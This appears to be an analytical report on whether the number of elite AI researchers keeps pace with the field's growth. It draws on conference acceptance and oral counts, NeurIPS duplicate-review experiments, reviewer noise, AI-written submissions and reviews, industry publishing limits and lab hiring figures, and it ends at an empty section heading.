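The table applies the test to series with both an elite count and a total headcount. The ICLR figures for 2024 to 2026 come from Paper Copilot, and those for 2023 come from Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary*. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers with selective membership, counted how many ICLR authors were its members. When a series has more than two years of data, the slope is fitted to all of them, so it can differ from the ratio of the two growth rates.

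| Elite series | Total | Period | Elite growth a year | Total growth a year | Slope | What mainly sets the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most-cited AI papers | AI papers in OpenAlex | 2023–2024 | 0% | 6.3% | 0 | Cut-off rule (fixed number) |
| ELLIS members with an ICLR paper | ICLR accepted papers | 2025–2026 | 7% | 44% | 0.2 | How many members ELLIS admits |
| Authors at top AI conferences | AI professionals on LinkedIn | One year, about 2018 | 19% | 66% | 0.3 | How many people adopt the label |
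| NeurIPS orals | NeurIPS submissions | 2013–2025 | 12% | 25% | 0.6 | Conference timetable |
| ICLR orals | ICLR submissions | 2023–2026 | 35% | 59% | 0.8 | Conference timetable |
| ICLR accepted papers | ICLR submissions | 2023–2026 | 50% | 59% | 0.9 | Cut-off rule (nearly a fixed share) |
| NeurIPS accepted papers | NeurIPS submissions | 2013–2025 | 25% | 25% | 1.0 | Cut-off rule (nearly a fixed share) |
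| NeurIPS authors | NeurIPS submissions | 2019–2025 | about 32% | 21% | about 1.4 | Longer author lists |
| NeurIPS accepted papers | AI papers in OpenAlex | 2013–2024 | 25% | 8.8% | 2.6 | Choice of total |

Five of the six slopes below 1 involve either a group whose size someone chooses or a total that grows when people relabel themselves. The sixth, for accepted papers at ICLR, is close to 1, the slope that a constant acceptance rate would produce.

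The slopes for orals are also imprecise. For NeurIPS, the 95% range is about 0.3 to 0.9, which would be reasonable evidence of slower growth if the number of talks depended on the number of excellent papers. For ICLR, with four years of data, the range is roughly −0.4 to 2.0. ICLR had 91, 86, 213 and 223 orals in those years, so nearly all of the growth happened in a single year.

The row for NeurIPS authors is the only one that attempts to count distinct people across a whole conference over several years. Its source is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which continues MacroPolo's tracker and has no evident connection with the anonymous "Version 3.0" site. Carnegie counts 25,677 "total authors" on 5,823 papers in 2025. If it counted people once for each paper they wrote, the average would be 4.4 authors per paper, fewer than in MacroPolo's 2022 sample.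 But La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of The Economist's article, reports almost 4,000 authors on 600 papers from the same conference, or 6.6 per paper. Carnegie's figure is therefore almost certainly a count of distinct people, who at that rate averaged about 1.5 papers each.

Carnegie's 5,823 papers must include special tracks, because the main track had only 5,290. Reducing Carnegie's author count in proportion leaves about 23,300 main-track authors, fewer than the 27,000 estimated earlier by assuming a constant number of slots per person. Annual growth since 2019 is then 31% to 33%, instead of 36%.

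This still compares people with papers. The number of authors per submission has presumably grown too, so the number of people submitting has probably grown faster than 21% a year, and the true slope is probably closer to 1. NeurIPS could settle this by using authors' OpenReview profiles to count the people who submitted in 2025 and comparing the total with the first tracker's 15,920 for 2019.

In another comparison based on a single dataset, Azad and Banu report that prolific authors are a rising share of all authors at NeurIPS, CVPR and ICCV, which means a slope above 1. However, their threshold is fixed at five papers, which gets easier to reach as author lists grow.

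### Why the choice of total matters so much

The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS grew by about 25% a year from 2013 to 2024. The slope of accepted papers is 1 against submissions to the conference and 2.6 against all AI papers in OpenAlex.

Counting only conference papers in OpenAlex makes the result more extreme. According to Stanford HAI, conferences published 36.6% of AI papers in 2013 and 23.8% in 2024. That works out to growth of under 5% a year in conference papers, and a slope of almost 5 for NeurIPS. Some recent papers may still be listed only in repositories, the sites where authors post work before publication. But even if every repository paper from 2024 ended up at a conference, and there had been no repository papers in 2013, conference papers would have grown by less than 12% a year.

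The leading machine-learning conferences have grown much faster than AI conferences as a group. At least part of this must come from established researchers switching to the leading conferences, which adds nobody to the field. Machine learning has also displaced older approaches to AI. Growth from that shift is real for machine learning but partly offset by declines in other areas of AI.

None of the totals covers the right group of people for a forecast of AGI. OpenAlex includes a lot of applied work, such as papers that use a standard image classifier on medical scans. NeurIPS submissions exclude people who publish elsewhere, and they rise when the conference becomes more fashionable. A better total would be everyone who published in a fixed, broad set of machine-learning venues, including those with little prestige.

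### When the tiers disagree

ICLR 2026 is the clearest recent case of two countries swapping rank between tiers. Mainland China led the United States in accepted papers, 43.7% to 31.9%, but trailed in orals, about 30% to 40%. 鉅亨網 reports these figures from the researcher Dmytro Lopushanskyy, who examined the institutions named on the accepted papers.

About 2.9% of Chinese papers became orals, compared with 5.2% of American papers. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 223 orals were a random draw from accepted papers, China would have had about 97, give or take 15, but it had about 67.

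A second count, in Data Party THU's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*, gives almost the same shares but is mislabeled. It lists 222 American and 158 Chinese "oral papers", but its regional figures add up to 549, more than twice the number of orals at the conference. It must be counting institutions, so a paper from three universities counts three times. This could exaggerate the American lead if American orals tend to involve more institutions.

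Counting people makes China's lead in the main tier larger. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 11,395 entries for China and 5,251 for the United States, or more than two to one, while China's lead in papers is less than 1.4 to one. (The page doesn't specify whether rejected papers are included, but the totals are too small to cover all the authors of 19,814 submissions.)

The ranking also reverses when only the most-cited papers are counted. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, China had 17.8% of all AI papers and the United States 7.3%, but the United States contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited papers and China to 41. Both countries' shares of all papers are too low because 39% of papers have no known country. Among the rest, China had 29% and the United States 12%. The United States contributed to 64 of the top 100 papers in 2021, so its share has fallen among the most-cited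 papers as well as in the total.

A gap between countries in orals per paper in one year lowers the slope only if the country with the lower rate is gaining share, as China is. Chinese institutions had 11% of NeurIPS authors in 2019, and the Carnegie Endowment puts the share of authors working in China in 2025 at 41%. If 2.9% of papers from China and 5.2% of papers from everywhere else reached the oral standard in both years, the world average would have fallen from about 4.9% to 4.3%. That would take about 2.5% a year off the growth of the elite. With author slots growing 36% a year, the slope would be 0.92.

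So even a large, permanent difference between countries would barely slow elite researchers. The difference may well shrink as Chinese laboratories gain experience.

The same Carnegie study found that 57% of the 2025 authors had a first degree from China, based on more than 10,000 people, while The Economist's smaller sample gave 51%. The apparent plateau after 2022 may therefore have been an accident of sampling, although Carnegie used AI tools to look people up, which could have introduced other errors.

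### What could explain a real gap

If a better count did find a slope below 1, the usual explanation would be that the field had attracted weaker researchers, lowering the average quality. There are signs of this at the bottom of the quality range. Desk rejections at ICLR, where organisers reject a paper without review, rose from 148 in 2025 to 907 in 2026, or from 1.3% to 4.6% of submissions, according to Paper Copilot. The increase accounts for about a fifth of the fall in the acceptance rate over the same period, from 31.7% to 27.0%.

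But newcomers may be inexperienced rather than weak, which would lead to a very different forecast. La Nación reports that 47% of China's AI researchers are students, against 30% in the West. Suppose it takes five years to become a top researcher and nobody leaves the field. The pool of experienced people then equals the total headcount from five years earlier. If a field's growth speeds up from 10% to 26% a year, the total more than triples over the next five years, while the experienced pool grows by only 61%. The slope for that period is 0.41. After that, the experienced pool also grows by 26% a year and the slope returns to 1.

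A forecaster who measured the slope during those five years would conclude that the elite grows at less than half the field's rate, and would be wrong about every later year. Tracking each year's entrants separately would reveal the mistake. If the 2020 entrants do as well after five years as the 2012 entrants did, the low slope came from inexperience, but if they do worse, average quality has fallen.

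Another possibility is that prestige, not talent, is limited. If good papers multiply faster than talks, the standard for a talk should rise, and the best NeurIPS posters of 2025 should be as useful as the orals of 2013. If average quality were falling instead, the best posters would be about as good as before. The limited-prestige explanation fits the orals better than any other, since their number depends on the conference timetable.

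Collaboration has the opposite effect and can hide a slowdown. From 2019 to 2025, the slope for papers accepted at NeurIPS was about 1.1, compared with 1.4 for their authors. The slopes differ because the number of authors per paper grew faster than the number of papers per author. If part of that difference only reflects a more generous custom for listing authors, the slope for people is too high. Counting first authors would give a rough check.

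If talent had really grown, the slope would be near or above 1 for papers, first authors and all authors, and the result would hold at other venues. It should also hold among people whose first AI paper was recent, which would rule out that established researchers had only switched conferences.

### Judging all years by one standard

All these tests need a standard that stays the same while the field grows. The 100 most-cited papers of each year and the winners of an annual prize are fixed in number, however many papers deserve to be included, so neither can provide that standard.

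A panel of researchers could judge papers from different years together, with no quota for any year, on whether each introduced something that other researchers were still using five years later. The counter would multiply the share of each year's papers that pass by the number published that year, then count their authors. The five-year limit matters because judges would recognise many of the papers and know how their ideas turned out, and older papers have had longer to prove useful.

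The sample would have to be large. If 2% of papers pass at the start, the field grows by 25% a year for ten years, and the true slope is Price's 0.75, the share that passes falls to about 1.1%. With 1,000 papers from each end of the period, about 20 would pass at the start and 11 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 from each end, the expected numbers are 40 and 23, and the study would have slightly better than even odds of distinguishing a slope of 0.75 from 1.

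A few dozen people could judge 4,000 papers in several weeks, since they would only have to give each one a yes or no. For comparison, NeurIPS reviewers handled more than five times as many submissions in 2025.

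## Testing whether conference selection finds the better researchers

NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same submissions, and the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Any count of elite researchers based on acceptances therefore includes many people who got in partly by luck and omits others because they were unlucky.

### Two committees for the same papers

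*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes an experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 170 of 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers randomly into two committees, and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered every topic. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

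*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of the experiment from 2021, which again duplicated 10% of submissions. This time the committees did not know about the experiment, whereas in 2014 the area chairs knew which papers were duplicates.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
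| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Papers not accepted by one committee that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In 2021 each committee accepted about 23% of all the papers, but 49% of those the other committee had accepted. A paper accepted by one committee was thus about twice as likely as the average paper to be accepted by the other, which makes acceptance a real but weak signal of quality.

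Both experiments have flaws. The 2014 sample is so small that a second committee might keep anywhere from 38% to 64% of the accepted papers. In 2021, authors knew their papers had two chances of acceptance, and for 50 papers they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. Authors also withdrew 118 of the 882 papers from both committees, so the committees could not disagree about them. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that disagreement rises to 26.6% without those papers.

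Much of the inconsistency comes from differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence divided each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part for how generous the reviewer generally is, and a part for that reviewer's opinion of that paper. Once they removed the effect of generosity, opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper, these differences of opinion alone meant that a second committee would accept only about 62% of the papers the first one chose.

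Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence in the 2021 experiment that reviewing had become noisier since 2014, although *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that arbitrariness grows with scale. Neither the 2014 nor the 2021 experiment covers today's scale, since the main track received more than twice as many submissions in 2025 as in 2021.

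### Orals and spotlights

The committees agreed even less on which papers deserved an oral or a spotlight. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for these tiers and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one match. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that organisers also consider whether a talk will interest a broad audience, which may be more subjective than scoring a paper.

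Papers that one committee recommended as orals or spotlights were not much safer from rejection by the other committee than posters were. The other committee accepted 28 of these 54 papers in some tier (52%), compared with 170 of 347 posters (49%). It accepted all six orals, though only as posters. If each had an even chance of acceptance, this would happen about once in 64 times, so orals may be safer than spotlights, but six papers are too few to establish it.

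This is a problem for MacroPolo's "most elite" group, which consists of researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation. A smaller group doesn't necessarily contain better researchers if the committee's opinions have more influence on who gets in.

### Scores and later citations

Disagreement between committees would matter less if higher-scoring papers were reliably more influential. Cortes and Lawrence checked citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations on a logarithmic scale was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two accepted papers.

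Part of this contrast arises because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Suppose scores and citations had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, both followed a normal distribution, and the conference accepted the quarter with the highest scores. The correlation would then be 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers may still be worse at judging strong papers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the raw contrast suggests.

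Data from ICLR 2020 fit the statistical explanation better. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) finds a correlation between score rank and citation rank of 0.17 among posters and 0.22 among rejected papers. The correlation across all submissions is 0.46, but much of that comes from the exposure that acceptance brings. Within spotlights and within orals, the correlation is about zero. There were only 107 spotlights and 48 orals, however, so a modest correlation could easily be missed.

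Orals as a group receive more citations than posters, at least in computer vision. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) reports that the median CVPR oral from 2008 had more than twice as many citations as the median poster. But giving a talk also attracts attention, so the difference doesn't prove that the organisers picked better papers. Posters from 2014 collected almost as many citations in five years as the 2008 orals had. This could mean that the number of good papers had grown faster than the number of talks, or just that papers in a growing field attract more citations.

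Accepted papers also vary widely in influence. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) found that at ten computer-science conferences, each conference's ten most-cited papers, roughly the top fifth, received 47% of all citations on average. The bottom half received between 9% and 17%.

### From papers to researchers

Most elite counts require only one accepted paper, so a researcher can qualify by submitting many papers instead of better ones. If every paper had a 25% chance of acceptance regardless of quality, a researcher would qualify 25% of the time with one submission, 68% with four, and 94% with ten.

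The same is true if quality affects acceptance. Suppose each paper by a strong researcher has a 40% chance of being accepted, and each paper by anyone else has a 20% chance. Someone else who submits four papers then has a 59% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 40% for a strong researcher who submits one.

Using several years of data can reduce the error, depending on the rule. The table assumes that everyone submits two papers a year and keeps the same chances per paper.

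| Rule for counting someone as elite | Strong researchers who pass | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least one acceptance in one year | 64% | 36% |
| At least one acceptance in five years | 99% | 89% |
| Acceptances in at least two of three years | 70% | 30% |
| At least 30% of submissions accepted over five years | 83% | 32% |
| At least 30% of submissions accepted over ten years | 87% | 20% |

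Requiring just one acceptance over a longer period makes the test worse, because almost everyone eventually passes. Requiring repeated acceptances or using the share of submissions accepted works better. Outsiders can calculate that share for ICLR, which reveals who wrote rejected papers once reviewing ends, but not for NeurIPS. A ten-year average responds slowly when growth changes.

In explaining its submission policies for 2027, ICLR says that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and that many of them had acceptance rates substantially below the conference's. Even so, someone who submits 21 papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

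Authors can also resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 at other venues, including 33 at ICML, 13 at ICLR and 15 at a later NeurIPS, though their search may have missed papers whose titles changed a lot. Those 61 papers are about 5% of the rejections, far below the 25% expected if authors had resubmitted every paper to one of these conferences with a fresh 25% chance of acceptance. But they would still add about 15% to the 414 papers presented at NeurIPS that year in a count that pools the three conferences.

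### How noise affects growth

Constant selection noise doesn't distort the measured growth rate when the elite and the field grow at the same rate, but it can hide a difference between their growth rates. Suppose 2,000 strong researchers and 8,000 others submit to a conference, with the table's one-year chances of passing of 64% and 36%. The elite count is 4,160, most of whom are not strong researchers. If the number of strong researchers rises by 50% while the number of others doubles, the count rises by 85%, close to the 90% growth in the whole field. In the slope test, which compares the elite's growth with the total's, the true slope would be 0.63, but the measured slope would be 0.96. A slope near 1 for conference authors is therefore weak evidence that the elite has kept up with the field.

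If selection becomes more random, the count of top researchers can rise even when their actual number doesn't. Suppose 1,000 researchers each submit four single-author papers to a conference that accepts 1,000 of the 4,000. If each researcher's four papers are equal in quality to one another and selection is perfect, the best 250 researchers get all the acceptances. With the same number of papers and the same acceptance rate, random selection would give about 684 researchers at least one acceptance, 2.7 times as many, because luck spreads the acceptances among more people.

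Real conferences fall between these extremes. If reviewing became noisier over time, the number of distinct authors would tend to grow faster than the number of good researchers.

### Whether reviewing has become noisier

The best recent evidence comes from Huang, an independent researcher who analysed 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. For each year, he estimated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between papers and how much from differences between reviewers. He then simulated two committees judging each paper that had received a decision. The committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years.

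In one version of the analysis, where every simulated committee has two reviewers, disagreement rises by 0.62 percentage points a year. But authors increasingly withdraw papers before a decision, and withdrawals reached 25% in 2025. Including withdrawn papers reduces the increase to 0.21 points a year, which could be due to chance.

These estimates cannot rule out a real rise in noise. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment using four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, well below the actual 26.6% among papers with a decision. A version that assumed much noisier reviewers came closer, at 25.6%. The method can therefore detect when reviewers are much more consistent than assumed, but it is poor at detecting when they are less consistent.

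NeurIPS could settle the question by repeating its 2021 experiment. Duplicating 10% of the 21,575 submissions in 2025 would have given about 2,150 papers, enough to detect a change of about three or four percentage points since then. That experiment increased the programme committee's workload by about 10%, a considerable burden when experienced reviewers are scarce.

The number of reviewers alone doesn't show a steady decline. The table's figures come from the conferences and their organisers, except for ICLR 2025, where the reviewer count comes from IMC's *Reflections on ICLR 2026* and the submission count from Huang.

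| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviewers per submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 1,474 | 0.88 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | over 8,000 | about 0.9 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 0.95 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,663 | 18,325 | 1.57 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 0.92 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 0.73 |

The fall at ICLR is partly uncertain because IMC gives 21,674 reviewers for 2026, which would make the ratio 1.11. At NeurIPS the ratio has risen slightly, so any shortage there must be of experienced reviewers. Su and Su, ICML's integrity chairs, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions are growing exponentially while the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly.

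Changes to procedure can also alter the noise from one year to the next. In 2025 NeurIPS relied less on bidding, in which reviewers ask for particular papers, because some people were using it to collude. It relied more on automatic matching, which the chairs believe introduced different kinds of noise. ICLR (2026) had a larger disruption when someone exploited a security flaw and released the identities of many authors and reviewers. The organisers reset all scores to what they were before authors replied, and gave each paper a new area chair. They report that decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, but that doesn't show that a second committee would have made the same decisions. An estimate of growth up to 2026 would be safer if it also used data from 2025.

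Submissions per person may matter more than any of these changes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 76,159 authors on the 24,661 papers submitted to ICML 2026. If those papers averaged 6.6 authors, like the later NeurIPS sample, people were on about 2.1 submissions each, on average, compared with 1.6 at NeurIPS in 2019. If each paper had a 25% chance of acceptance, that increase would raise the share of people with at least one accepted paper from about 37% to 45%. Over seven years, this would add about 3% a year to measured growth in the elite without any increase in talent. The estimate is rough because it compares two different conferences and assumes everyone submits the average number of papers.

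New submission limits could push the count the other way. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 submissions, and at most one without a co-author qualified to review. ICLR acknowledges that this gives qualified researchers an incentive to put their names on work they didn't contribute to. A fall in the number of authors between 2026 and 2027 might therefore reflect the limits, and some senior researchers could appear on more papers than before.

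### Papers and reviews written by language models

Language models make it easier to submit more papers, which can raise a researcher's chance of getting at least one accepted even if the papers get worse. Someone who submits two papers with a 25% chance each has a 44% chance of at least one acceptance, while someone who submits eight with a 10% chance each has a 57% chance.

There were already signs of this at ICLR 2026. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports Pangram's finding that 9% of submissions were more than half AI-written. ICLR rejected papers without review when its chairs confirmed that the papers cited nonexistent publications. About 20% of submissions had no author on the list of reviewers, and ICLR says many of these clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content. Those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate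 of papers with an author on the programme committee, so reviewers filtered out many of them. But ICLR also describes many papers in this group as excellent, and excluding the whole group would remove some good newcomers.

AI-written reviews appear to be more common than AI-written papers. Pangram classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated, but *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this is an industry estimate that has not been peer reviewed. Detectors also struggle with text written partly by AI, and *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that its counts of AI-generated reviews probably understate how many reviewers had some help from AI.

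In 2026, ICML ran a randomised experiment to test its rules on using language models in peer review. Kim and colleagues assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy that banned language models, and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, respectively, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32.

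This is reassuring about the choice of policy, but less so about AI reviewing in general. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use, so both groups included AI users. The experiment also compared averages, which can stay the same even if different papers are accepted. NeurIPS's *AI Reviewing Experiment* will have area chairs rate reviews without knowing how much AI help the reviewer had, but it won't measure whether two committees agree either.

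AI could even make reviewing look more consistent while making it less accurate. If many reviewers use similar models, two committees may agree because both favor the papers those models rate highly. In a simpler example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. A future experiment with less disagreement than in 2021 would therefore not prove that selection had improved.

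Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier test at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught an error the experimenters had inserted, while GPT-4 could detect some such errors.

### What acceptance still measures well

Many disagreements between committees concern papers that could reasonably be accepted or rejected. In 2021 the area chairs could mark a decision as one they would be willing to change. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted such cases as agreement, disagreement fell from 23% to 16%. Of the responses they collected about the disputed papers, 48% described a borderline case with no real disagreement. Two committees that were each unanimous reached opposite decisions on only 24 of the 882 papers.

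Reviewers are also better at filtering out weak work than at ranking the best, which gives some support to a main-track count. Of the papers that one committee did not accept in 2021, the other also did not accept 85%. Random decisions would have given 77%, so this is weaker evidence than it looks, but the link between scores and citations among rejected papers supports the same conclusion. Conference acceptance is therefore more reliable for excluding the weakest part of the field than for identifying its top 2%.

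Totals are also steadier than individual decisions. The two committees in 2021 disagreed on about half of the papers they accepted, but accepted 206 and 195, a difference of about 5%. Random errors therefore have little effect on the size of the count in any one year. Some of this stability comes from NeurIPS's steady acceptance rate, so it does not show that the committees measured the number of good papers accurately. For country shares, errors unrelated to country mostly cancel out across thousands of authors.

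Errors that many reviewers share do not cancel out in a larger sample. For example, if reviewers in one research area consistently give lower scores than those in another, measured growth could change when researchers move between areas, even if their ability stays the same.

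## Research effort that papers and citations miss

Even a perfect review process can select only from the papers that researchers submit. Some of the best researchers publish little or nothing, mostly because they work for companies that keep their results private. AI systems also do some of the research now, but they aren't listed as authors. Leaving out these groups distorts estimates of growth only if their share of the total changes. The share of company researchers who publish little or nothing has probably risen since about 2022, although the evidence is indirect.

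### Limits on publishing

The best-documented limits on publishing are at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting of papers to protect its lead. The report was based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months and that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the 2017 Google work behind today's large language models. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

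An embargo has little lasting effect on a yearly count of papers. Suppose a laboratory's strategic papers increase by 27% a year, and it starts holding each one for six months. In the first year, only the papers finished in the first half come out, so the number published falls by about 40%. The number more than doubles the next year, then grows by 27% a year again, but stays about 11% lower than it would have been without the embargo. Papers that never appear matter more, and outsiders have no list of them.

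John Ioannidis, who also works on the Stanford/Elsevier citation database, led a study of 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 52% of them had never led a paper. OpenAI's papers received 39% of the citations in the dataset, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more papers. According to China Science Daily (2026), the study counted only papers whose first or corresponding author worked at the company, and it did not track blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies prefer. The study also gives a single total for 1998 to 2025, so it cannot show whether companies have become more secretive.

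Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told the newspaper that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosing theirs.

### Industry's share of conference papers

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* finds that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author has fallen notably at five leading conferences since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers funded by large technology companies fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds that the share of papers with an industry author peaked later in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, reaching 36% in 2022. All three peaks came before DeepMind's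 2025 rules, so those rules did not start the decline.

Industry's share of papers can fall even if companies publish as many as before. The five conferences published 82% more papers in 2024 than in 2021, so industry's share would have had to fall by more than 45% for its number of papers to shrink. Rapid growth in papers from universities, especially in China, could account for much of the decline in share.

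The funding figures are more suggestive. The five conferences grew by 18% from 2020 to 2022. If the conferences in the funding study grew at the same rate, large technology companies funded about 3% fewer papers in 2022 than in 2020. Since these companies were adding researchers, roughly flat output would mean a widening gap between their research effort and their published papers.

### How fast the laboratories have grown

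*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data company Zeki. The number of research and engineering staff has grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Hiring for such jobs across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022.

The highest rates are a poor measure of the field as a whole, because OpenAI and Anthropic started small and recruit heavily from rivals. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Each move raises one laboratory's headcount but not the world total. Hiring figures can also overstate growth. DeepMind now hires about two people for each one who leaves, so about half of its recruits replace departures.

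Adding the missing people to an elite count could lower its growth rate. Zeki tracks 20,900 people at ten companies, which may be an undercount because it relies on public information. If this group grew by 23% a year, it had about 9,100 people four years earlier. Suppose a second group, with no members in common, started that period with 10,000 conference authors and grew by 32% a year, roughly the rate at NeurIPS. The combined total would have grown by 28% a year. In practice, some company staff are also conference authors, and many are engineers who might not qualify as elite.

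### A laboratory that publishes less

The gap between research effort and publication counts can also widen when researchers stop publishing. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers and publishes 100 papers a year, each with five authors, and no researcher is on more than one. Over four years it doubles its staff to 1,000 and its papers per researcher fall by half, so it still publishes 100 papers a year with 500 authors. Counts of papers or authors therefore show no growth, although the laboratory's research effort has grown by 19% a year.

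The effect on the total depends on what share of the elite works at such laboratories. The table assumes that the rest of the elite also doubles in number in four years and keeps publishing as before.

| Share of the elite at these laboratories at the start | True growth a year | Measured growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.9% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 18.9% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 18.9% | 10.7% |

The last row may be plausible for the United States. Nearly half of the Chinese-educated researchers that Sheehan and Zhuang found still at American institutions worked for companies, though some of those companies may publish as much as they used to.

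The loss is probably heaviest among the top researchers the count is meant to capture. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, published on Schneier on Security, cites a 2025 model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers ten years in with average citations. If many of them publish less after moving, the elite count grows more slowly than headcount, even though the field has kept its best people.

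A conference count drops in the first year, while citation lists register the change late.

### Counting from company rosters

One partial fix is to take names from companies' own papers and technical reports. Johnston and Zegart (2026) did this for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*. In April 2025 they looked up the records of the 223 researchers behind its first five papers. Their update covers seven papers and 356 researchers, 31 of whom are named on all seven.

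The median researcher had 249 citations in the first study and 681 in the update. For the core group, the median rose from about 700 to 1,200. Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the rise to how quickly the field took up DeepSeek's 2025 papers. Each author is credited with all of a paper's citations, so one paper with 150 authors and 400 citations adds 400 to each author's total, nearly as much as the rise in the full group's median. Most of the full group would have missed a fixed threshold of 500 citations in 2025, but most would have met it in 2026.

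The rise from 223 to 356 doesn't measure how fast DeepSeek's staff grew, because the list keeps people who have left and the update used a stricter rule for inclusion. The core group includes only people who appear on every paper, so a new paper can remove people from it but can't add any. Its steady size is good evidence that the core has stayed together.

A long author list also doesn't show who did what. Someone who designed a training method and someone who cleaned data for a week are each listed once, and the company decides whom to include. A company that worries about rivals' recruiters could list fewer people. Looking people up leaves gaps too, since Johnston and Zegart knew the affiliations of only 271 of the 356 people.

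A usable series would need to count only the people named in each year's reports from a fixed set of laboratories, excluding anyone already counted through a conference. The test of quality would then be whether a company hired the person and named them on a report. The cut-off would depend partly on budget, because a laboratory that raises more money can add names without finding better researchers.

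### Pay as a weight

Pay could in principle reflect differences in quality among people who don't publish. Nolan describes offers that resemble professional athletes' salaries, and stock that can make early employees billionaires. But adding up pay would be a poor measure, because if a bidding war doubled everyone's pay, the total would double even though the same people were doing the same work.

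A better measure would group researchers by pay and weight each group's growth by its share of total pay, much as economists adjust a workforce for skill. Suppose 100 stars receive 40% of the pay and their number grows by 10% a year, while 900 others receive 60% and grow by 30%. Headcount grows by 28%, and the pay-weighted total grows by 22%. But if competition for the stars raises their share of pay to 60%, the weighted rate drops to 18%, even though both groups grow at the same rates as before.

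Pay also depends on the employer. A professor may do equally important work for a fraction of a company salary, and a doctoral student for even less. Part of the attraction of OpenAI and Anthropic is stock issued before a public listing, whose value depends on what investors later think of the company. Herald Business reports that the Ioannidis study found a correlation of 0.017 between a company's valuation and its number of papers. Valuations might still reflect good unpublished research, but nobody outside the companies can check. Anyone ranking researchers by pay would also need records that companies rarely disclose.

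### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

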